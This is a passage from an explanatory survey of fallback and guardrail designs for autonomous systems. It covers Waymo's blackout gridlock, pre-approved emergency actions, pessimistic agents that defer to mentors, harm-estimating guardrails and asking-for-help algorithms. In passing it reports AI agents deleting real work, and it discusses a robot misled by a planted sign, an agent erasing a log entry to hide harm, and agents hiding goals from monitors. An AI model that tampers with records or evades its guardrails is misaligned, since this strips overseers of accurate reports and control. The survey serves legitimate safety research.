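Two years later, robotaxis from another company, Waymo, caused problems in San Francisco by waiting for remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go and stays stopped until it gets an answer.

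This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some signals had failed by noon without causing its cars notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and took longer to answer. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A small increase in requests can cause long waits once the staff are fully occupied. Suppose remote assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. Stationary cars that block junctions may also cause problems for other cars, which then send requests of their own.

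Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that officially counted as needing outside help, a total of at least 53 hours standing still. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that ordinary traffic caused some of them. All these figures come from the company, not from an independent investigation.

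The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars could therefore usually handle a dark signal, and a test of one car at one junction might well have found nothing wrong. The fallback failed because too many cars relied on the same group of people at once.

Where the cars waited also mattered. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* quotes San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, saying the city had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

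Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, which would have made remote help impossible. Waymo later said the cause was the backlog of requests. Koopman had told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard of safety, as he had been urging for four years. Under J3016, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a car simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for an answer, when a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system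 handles each car separately. The industry may soon change the term to "mitigated risk condition", which would be a weaker claim but would still not set a minimum standard.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information so that they request confirmation less often. This reduces the load on remote staff but also removes a human check from some crossings.

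California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must direct its fleet to leave such an area within two minutes of receiving the order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rules also require access to a manual override. Unlike the definition in J3016, they cover what a whole fleet does in an emergency.

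The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, so a stationary car could not maintain its fallback indefinitely. Many people nearby had lost mobile service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

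Lurie then asked the state for stricter standards. His letter, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), cited reports that the manual overrides had not worked as designed. He wanted companies to prove that their systems could handle large incidents. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of first responders.

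In August, state regulators nevertheless allowed Waymo to expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start services in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, but for a different problem. The main reason, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

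The two incidents seem to call for opposite rules. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and many of the Waymo cars should have moved. A fixed instruction such as "always pull over" or "always wait for help" would have been wrong in one of them. The right fallback depends on the state of the car and its surroundings, and on whether help can arrive in time. (When a system should ask a supervisor at all is a separate problem with its own theory.)

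### Emergency actions approved in advance

One way to avoid relying on a single response is to approve several emergency actions in advance and specify when each is allowed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots whose plans come from a language model. The main concern is that someone could mislead the model. For example, a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Room 101 might read a sign directing it to Room 103 instead. The trip could be physically safe even though nobody with authority had approved it.

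Before the robot starts, an operator signs a digital description of the job, which lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. A program outside the language model compares each proposed action with this description, and a separate check tests whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

For ordinary actions, the system *fails closed*, which means it rejects the action if there is any fault. An expired job description, a missing detail, outdated information about the robot's position or an error in the checking program would each block the action. The system gives a reason and may ask for clarification or a newly signed job. Chepuri and Srivastava warn in particular against a robot controller that carries out the language model's raw command because the checker is unavailable.

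If the system blocked every action, a fault could prevent the robot from getting out of danger. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy. Their examples are stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The robot may use each action only in states that meet narrow conditions.

Those conditions matter because none of the four actions is safe everywhere. A robot that stops in a fire door may trap people behind it. Releasing its grip may free someone's hand or drop a heavy object on someone's foot. The route to the safe position may be blocked, and the person it asks may be busy with other robots. The conditions must also rely on information that an attacker can't easily fake, or false warnings could keep a robot stationary all day.

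In 240 trials with two language models, misleading instructions led the models to propose 109 actions outside the signed job, and the checker rejected them all. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. These results support the rule for ordinary actions but provide little evidence about the emergency set, because Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected the system to a full robot simulator.

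Their experiments also showed how easy it is to get a condition wrong. One job was meant to let the robot return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery. The policy left out that condition, so the checker accepted a return it should have blocked. After the researchers added the condition, the checker rejected the same action.

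## Planning for the worst plausible case

Emergency actions that designers approve in advance cover only the dangers those designers thought of, and a capable agent may meet far more situations than anyone could list. An alternative that needs no list is for the agent to consider several explanations of its situation and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the explanations that are still plausible.

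### Choosing by the worst result

A *world-model* is a hypothesis about how the world responds to an agent's actions, precise enough to give each possible result a probability. Suppose the clean-up agent has one folder left and three world-models. In the first, which has 90% of the agent's belief, the folder is disposable. In the second, with 8%, a running job still needs it. In the third, with 2%, the folder is a link to the developer's real work. The agent can delete the contents, move them to a holding area, or ask the developer and wait. Each result gets a score from 0 to 1:

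| | Disposable (90%) | In use (8%) | Link to real work (2%) | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| Move | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score deletes the contents, while an agent that compares the worst score for each action asks instead. The second agent ignores a model's probability once the model counts as plausible, so the 2% model determines its choice just as a 40% model would.

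Maximizing the expected score can also lead to caution, if the scores reflect how bad each outcome is. If deleting the real work scored −10 instead of 0, deletion would average 0.724 and the agent would move the files. The pessimistic rule is most useful when nobody has worked out how bad the worst result is, or when the 2% is a poor estimate.

The rule cannot guide the agent's choice if the agent considers every conceivable model. Every action, including asking, is disastrous in some model, so all the worst scores are equally bad. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, which found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Gaskett also tried a milder assumption, that the agent will take the worst available action at some future steps and the best one at the rest.

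### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter instead limit which models the agent considers. Their agent, an idealised reinforcement learner, gives each world-model a *prior weight*, which is its degree of belief in that model before it has observed anything. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It keeps models in descending order of weight until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction, β.

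In the example, an agent with β = 0.85 keeps only the first model and deletes the contents. With β = 0.95, it keeps the first two and moves the files, because that action has the highest worst-case score, 0.7. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and asks. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

If M is the set of models the agent has kept, and V(π, ν) is the value of following policy π when model ν is true, the agent chooses

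the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in M.

The value is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent compares whole policies, so it considers where a plan could lead as well as the result of the next action.

Evidence can make the agent less cautious. Suppose it finds that nothing in the folder has changed for a month. The probability of this is 50% if the folder is disposable and 5% under either of the other models. The weights become 98.9%, 0.9% and 0.2%. With β = 0.99, the agent now drops the third model and moves the files instead of asking.

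A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything new, so it may never see the evidence that would reassure it. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. At each step, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor as follows:

1. It picks one world-model at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. It picks a hypothesis about the mentor's policy in the same way.
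2. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor policy in that world.
3. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a random positive number Z, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with X = 0.9 and Y = 0.5 defers with probability 20%. Lowering X to 0.6 reduces the probability to 5%. The agent defers more often when the mentor might do much better. When Y is 0, even the agent's best plan might earn nothing, and the mentor always decides.

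Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They can't say how long this takes. In an environment that may contain traps, meaning mistakes an agent can never recover from, there is no general limit on how much reward an agent can lose while learning.

### Why the agent respects precedent

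The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, so either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. This holds even if nobody has described the event to the agent or thought of it.

The proof starts from the true world-model and constructs a second one, here called the stopping model. The two are identical until the event happens. After that, the stopping model predicts zero reward forever.

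1. Until the event happens, both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Evidence can't favour either of them, so the stopping model's weight remains a fixed multiple, c, of the true model's weight.
2. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the stopping model alone weighs more than that, the agent must have kept it.
3. In the stopping model, an action that causes the event earns nothing from then on. Any policy that begins with such an action therefore has a worst-case value of 0.
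4. If some other policy has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses.

The argument fails if misleading evidence reduces the true model's weight so far that the agent drops the stopping model. This is unlikely, because the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If the true model starts with weight w, the stopping model starts with c·w, and it can shrink by a factor of c·w/(1 − β) before the agent may drop it. The probability that the agent never causes the event by itself is therefore at least

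1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

| c | w | β | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.9999999 | 0.889 |

An agent with β = 0.99 sounds very cautious, but the first row gives no guarantee at all. (It may still behave safely. The theorem just doesn't show that it will.)

Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise w, because the agent learns about the true world before it acts alone. It doesn't raise c, because no observation made before the event can distinguish the two models. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the event takes 20 bits to describe, c is about one in a million, as in the last row, and β has to be extremely close to 1.

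An agent that pessimistic also avoids many harmless new events, because the theorem applies to them too. The first backup to a new disk is as unprecedented as the first deletion of a home directory. The mentor can remove these restrictions one at a time. If the mentor makes the backup and rewards continue, this contradicts the stopping model for backups, so that model's weight falls to zero.

There must also be a program that could recognise the event from the agent's history within limits on time and memory, though nobody has to write it. The event "the agent starts a program that will never halt" fails this condition, because recognising it would require solving the halting problem.

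### What the theorem assumes

The true world has to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including, in effect, every world a computer could simulate, but then no real computer could do the calculations. They describe the agent as tractable only for very simple sets of models and offer it as a guide for approximations.

An approximation might use a few neural networks as world-models, all trained on the same data, so they could all make the same mistake. If every model available to Claude Code in the September 2026 incident had treated the links as ordinary folders, planning for the worst would have changed nothing. The proof also needs a stopping model for each event that people want to avoid, and a few trained networks are unlikely to include one.

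The theorem restricts only the agent's own actions, so safety also depends on the mentor. One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows that a mentor who behaves well alone is not enough. An agent repeatedly chooses heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2, while the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the coin is biased will eventually become 99% certain that it is, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

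That certainty is an unprecedented event, so the theorem applies to it. Together, the two results imply that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably leaves the final, decisive choice to the mentor, after its own earlier choices have largely created the situation. The mentor therefore has to act safely in situations the agent has created, including ones the mentor would rarely have reached alone.

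The example also shows that the agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest, informally, that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform a human, because people miss many patterns that are at least 99% likely to be real. However, β = 0.99 may be too low for the theorem to guarantee anything. So their arguments for usefulness and safety apply most clearly to agents with different settings, and they have no experiments to show whether one setting could provide both.

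### Estimating the risk of a single action

Checking one proposed action takes less work than comparing whole policies. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and rejects it if the estimate is above a limit. Any system can propose the action. The guardrail needs data that contain information about harm, and the paper leaves open how to produce such data.

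They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the others can outweigh the right one. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true probability can't be higher, but one eccentric member can block everything. The guardrail therefore has to consider how plausible each theory is.

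Suppose the probability that deletion causes harm is 1%, 50% and 90% under the three models of the folder. The average, weighted by belief in each model, is 6.7%. Bengio and colleagues prove guarantees for two estimates that are more cautious than this average.

If the observations are independent and come from the same source, the guardrail can multiply each theory's weight by its estimate of harm and adopt the estimate of the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.009, 0.04 and 0.018, so it adopts the second theory's estimate, 50%. Once the guardrail has enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

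Another method does not assume that observations are independent, because an agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.05, the third theory would need a weight of 0.05 but has only 0.02, so the guardrail drops it and the estimate is 50%. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps the theory and the estimate is 90%. If the limit were 10%, the agent could delete the folder only under the plain average.

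The second method's guarantee relies on the same fact as Cohen and Hutter's proof, that evidence rarely reduces the true theory's weight very far. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates any action's risk. For a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game. An agent makes up to 25 choices among ten options with random rewards. The average rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible theories of the pattern. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. Seeking high rewards therefore leads the agent towards danger, as seeking profit might.

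Over 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail with a low α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, even with a fairly high limit on risk. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. Intermediate settings performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The experiment therefore gives little practical reason to prefer the cautious estimate over the average.

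The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which helps explain why the guarantee is so restrictive here. In practice, the guardrail overestimated the risk at higher values of α much more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, most of these overestimates were for less dangerous actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

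Limiting the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk. With a 10% limit, the game often exploded even when the guardrail used the true theory. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The data about harm may be unreliable as well. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone *records* harm. Evidence can't separate them as long as the records are correct, because they make the same predictions. If an agent deletes a file and the log entry about it, the missing entry supports the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the first time the records are wrong, so it can block the tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that could seize control of its own reward, but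 they describe it as informal and call for more rigour.

### Where the Scientist AI programme stands

Calculating exact weights for all plausible theories is infeasible outside small games. Scientist AI is a proposal to train a neural network to estimate the resulting probabilities. Its leading advocate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

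*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that checks every action another AI proposes and blocks or replaces those above a harm threshold. The paper leaves open whether the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

A guardrail with its own goals could deliberately underestimate a risk, so the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, is supposed to have no goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with current assistants, which developers train to please their users. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers. The data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

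*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) provides the current formal case. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without the release, using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.65. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction", which can trigger a fallback.

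This rule uses the Predictor's overall probability, averaged over hypotheses, rather than the probability under the most alarming plausible theory. Its caution comes from the choice of threshold. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. For example, a guardrail for a car on a motorway would still need a safe way to stop the car.

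The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would make a specified harm much more likely even with the guardrail in place. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among Predictors with the same degree of error. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

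Bengio and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect both numbers to be small. Serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and training never rewards the Predictor for producing them. But the bound is only as reliable as these arguments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test their assumptions.

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. An honest Predictor can still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts has to achieve, but provides no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety do not conflict in this design applies to the Predictor and does not determine how many harmless actions a guardrail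 would block.

LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work in September 2026. In November, Be Giant said that researchers were still building the Scientist AI system.

### Releasing an action only if every retained world allows it

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. The proposed system stands between an agent and its tools. It keeps a set of plausible worlds and releases an action only if the action is safe in all of them. This is the pessimistic rule with two scores, safe and unsafe.

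In SafeCommit's example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a completion notice. The agent's memory contains a folder path and an address. SafeCommit considers three possible worlds. In the first, both memories are correct. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would be unsafe. In the third, the address is outdated or was planted by an attacker, so sending the email would be unsafe. SafeCommit releases neither action because each is unsafe in at least one world.

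The agent then looks for a *probe*, a check with few side effects that could rule out the worlds blocking an action. Before deleting the folder, it can check who owns the folder and whether it is a link. Before sending the email, it can look up the address in a directory. SafeCommit chooses the probe expected to rule out the most blocking worlds for the resources it uses. A general question such as "are you sure?" might rule out none. If no probe is worthwhile or the budget runs out, the agent waits for more evidence, refers the decision to someone else, or gives up.

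SafeCommit uses past cases to determine which worlds are plausible. It scores each world by how badly that world fits the evidence, including the age and source of each memory. Developers calculate the same score for the true world in past cases where they know the answer, and set a cutoff that includes the true world in at least a fraction 1 − α of those cases. With 2,000 past cases and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 1,901st lowest score. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's method, SafeCommit requires no prior weight for the true world, but new cases have to resemble the old ones.

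If its rules about what is safe in each world are correct, SafeCommit can release an unsafe action only when the true world is missing from its set. The cutoff may exclude the true world, with probability at most α. The system may also have failed to propose it, with a probability that Akewar and Ranjan call β (unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β). The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most α + β.

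They tested the method on simulated cases with three to six worlds each, ten runs of 4,000 cases, and α = 0.05. In these tests the system always proposed the true world, so β was 0:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the single most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
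| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without probes, the agent is safe mostly because it refuses to act in more than half of the cases. Probes recover almost all of the lost usefulness without making the agent noticeably less safe, and a single probe reduces fallbacks to 2.4%. Much of the improvement over acting on one world comes from probing at all, since even a random probe reduces unsafe actions to 4.8%.

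Probing is unusually attractive in the simulation because every probe gives a correct answer and does no harm, whereas Claude's test of Guillemot's unfinished safeguard erased a home directory. The developers also specified in advance which actions are safe in each world. Akewar and Ranjan present the results as a check of the mechanism and do not claim that a deployed agent would do as well.

The bound applies to one decision, and an agent may make hundreds. If each decision independently had a 2.6% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 decisions would be about 93%. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. To keep the total below 5% over 100 decisions, α would have to be 0.0005 for each, and 2,000 past cases would be barely enough to set the cutoff.

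More past cases would not help if the system never proposes the true world. In a separate test, Akewar and Ranjan removed the true world from the proposals about 10% of the time, and unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. The fallback rate stayed at zero because a wrong action could be safe in every remaining world, so nothing triggered the fallback.

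## Asking for help and abstaining

When no check is worth making, SafeCommit can refer a decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter's agent also leaves some choices to a mentor, but it decides when to do so by comparing values across many world-models, which is rarely feasible. A simpler rule is to ask whenever the situation is unlike any the agent already has advice for.

### Why permanent mistakes break ordinary guarantees

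Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the difference between its results and those of some reference policy. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step falls towards zero as the agent gains experience. This allows any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare.

That is a poor guarantee when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the agent has about a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding disaster. A constant small risk adds up too, as it did over SafeCommit's repeated decisions. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

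Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure an agent's success by its probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability. Regret is the mentor's overall probability minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has 95%, the regret is 0.04.

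The agent never observes these payoffs, because it sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Total regret can shrink even though a longer run has more opportunities for disaster, because the agent knows T in advance and sets stricter standards for longer runs.

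### When advice carries over

An agent that asks only some of the time has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe as the right advice in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any other situation x′:

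|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The constant L limits how much risk is added, per unit of distance, when advice for one situation is used in another. If L is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

Whether this is realistic depends on how the agent measures distance. If its description of a folder omits whether the folder is a link, the Windows junctions in the September 2026 incident would be very close to ordinary folders. The mentor's advice to delete an ordinary folder would then seem to apply to a link to live files.

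Even with local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. Each risky choice has, on average, only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if half of the guesses are wrong, the agent makes about 450,000 risky choices, and its chance of avoiding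 catastrophe falls to about 0.001%.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result under either of two conditions:

- The class has finite *VC dimension*, and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For policies of the form "delete folders older than some number of days", it is 1. With two folders of different ages, no such policy deletes the newer one and keeps the older one.
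- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary who picks the situations one by one can force on the best possible learner. In this case the situations can come in any order. This condition is stricter, and the age policies fail it if age can be any fraction of a day.

With a mentor and local generalization, an agent can avoid catastrophe under the same standard conditions that allow it to learn when no mistake is permanent.

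### How the algorithm decides

For a choice between two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent replaces the class of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives each policy on the list equal weight.
2. In each round, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, however familiar the situation is. If it asks, it reduces the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer, and selects a policy that fits the answer best.
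3. If it doesn't ask, it selects a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. It looks at the action the selected policy recommends, and searches its records for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different, it asks, takes the mentor's action and records it.
5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The random questions limit how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how much risk each of those choices can add. If the agent makes at most 200 wrong choices, and none adds more than 0.001 percentage points of risk, the total added risk is at most 0.2 percentage points. The search in step 4 counts only situations in which the mentor chose the same action, so a record of the mentor keeping a similar folder does not count as a reason to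 delete this one.

The number of questions an agent asks depends heavily on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over T rounds, it grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), while regret shrinks as T to the power −1/(2n + 1). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with a million rounds would ask in about 10% of them if n is 1, but in about 72% if n is 10. Unless situations are simple to describe, the agent is therefore guaranteed to become self-sufficient only in the very long run.

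### When actions change what happens next

That model has no measure of the agent's usefulness, and the agent faces the same sequence of situations as the mentor it is compared with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to an agent that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine what it faces next.

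Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Some measures of regret would count an agent that ends up in Hell as a success, because every action there is equally bad, so any action it takes is one of the best available. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total rewards of their separate runs.

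The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learner, which sees the correct action after every round, and adapts it to see the correct action only in randomly chosen rounds. The second adds the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows, without changing the algorithm, that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every problem of this kind also earns almost as much as the mentor, because its actions keep it in states much like those the mentor would reach.

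Over T steps, the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured here as a sum. If that regret is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 of a possible million points. The new analysis also reduces the number of questions the agent asks. In the same rough calculation, the agent asks in 3% of rounds when n is 1 and in 53% when n is 10.

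Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Compiling the list of policies takes too much computation, and the agent needs a perfect measure of how familiar each situation is, which nobody knows how to make. They suggest that a set of recorded examples could let the agent skip many of its early questions.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method for limiting how often an agent acts alone when asking for help would have improved its output. If asking would help in 2,000 rounds and the limit is 5%, the agent may act alone in up to 100 of them. This is useful when mistakes are recoverable, but the measure treats a failure to ask that leads to a clumsy sentence the same as one that leads to a deleted database.

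### Acting or abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has nobody to ask for help and can only *commit* or *abstain*. Committing means following a policy the agent already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns zero. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward after committing, but if it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

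They assume that the existing policy does some good in one fully familiar situation, and measure the unfamiliarity of other situations by their distance from it. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the policy earns a reward of 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 2, its reward at a distance of 3 could be as low as −5.5. The further away a situation is, the worse it could be, though unfamiliar situations aren't necessarily bad.

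Two theorems show why the agent needs caution and when caution isn't enough. Many standard learning algorithms start by trying every option once. But if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero. For example, suppose there are 1,000 rounds, each at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. The agent could lose 999 points by committing once to find out what happens, or forgo 1,000 points by always abstaining.

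Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, about 13.8 for a million rounds. The algorithm divides the area inside into small cells and commits in each one until it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. If situations arrive independently from a fixed source, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero, though slowly when situations take many measurements to describe or are often far outside the boundary.

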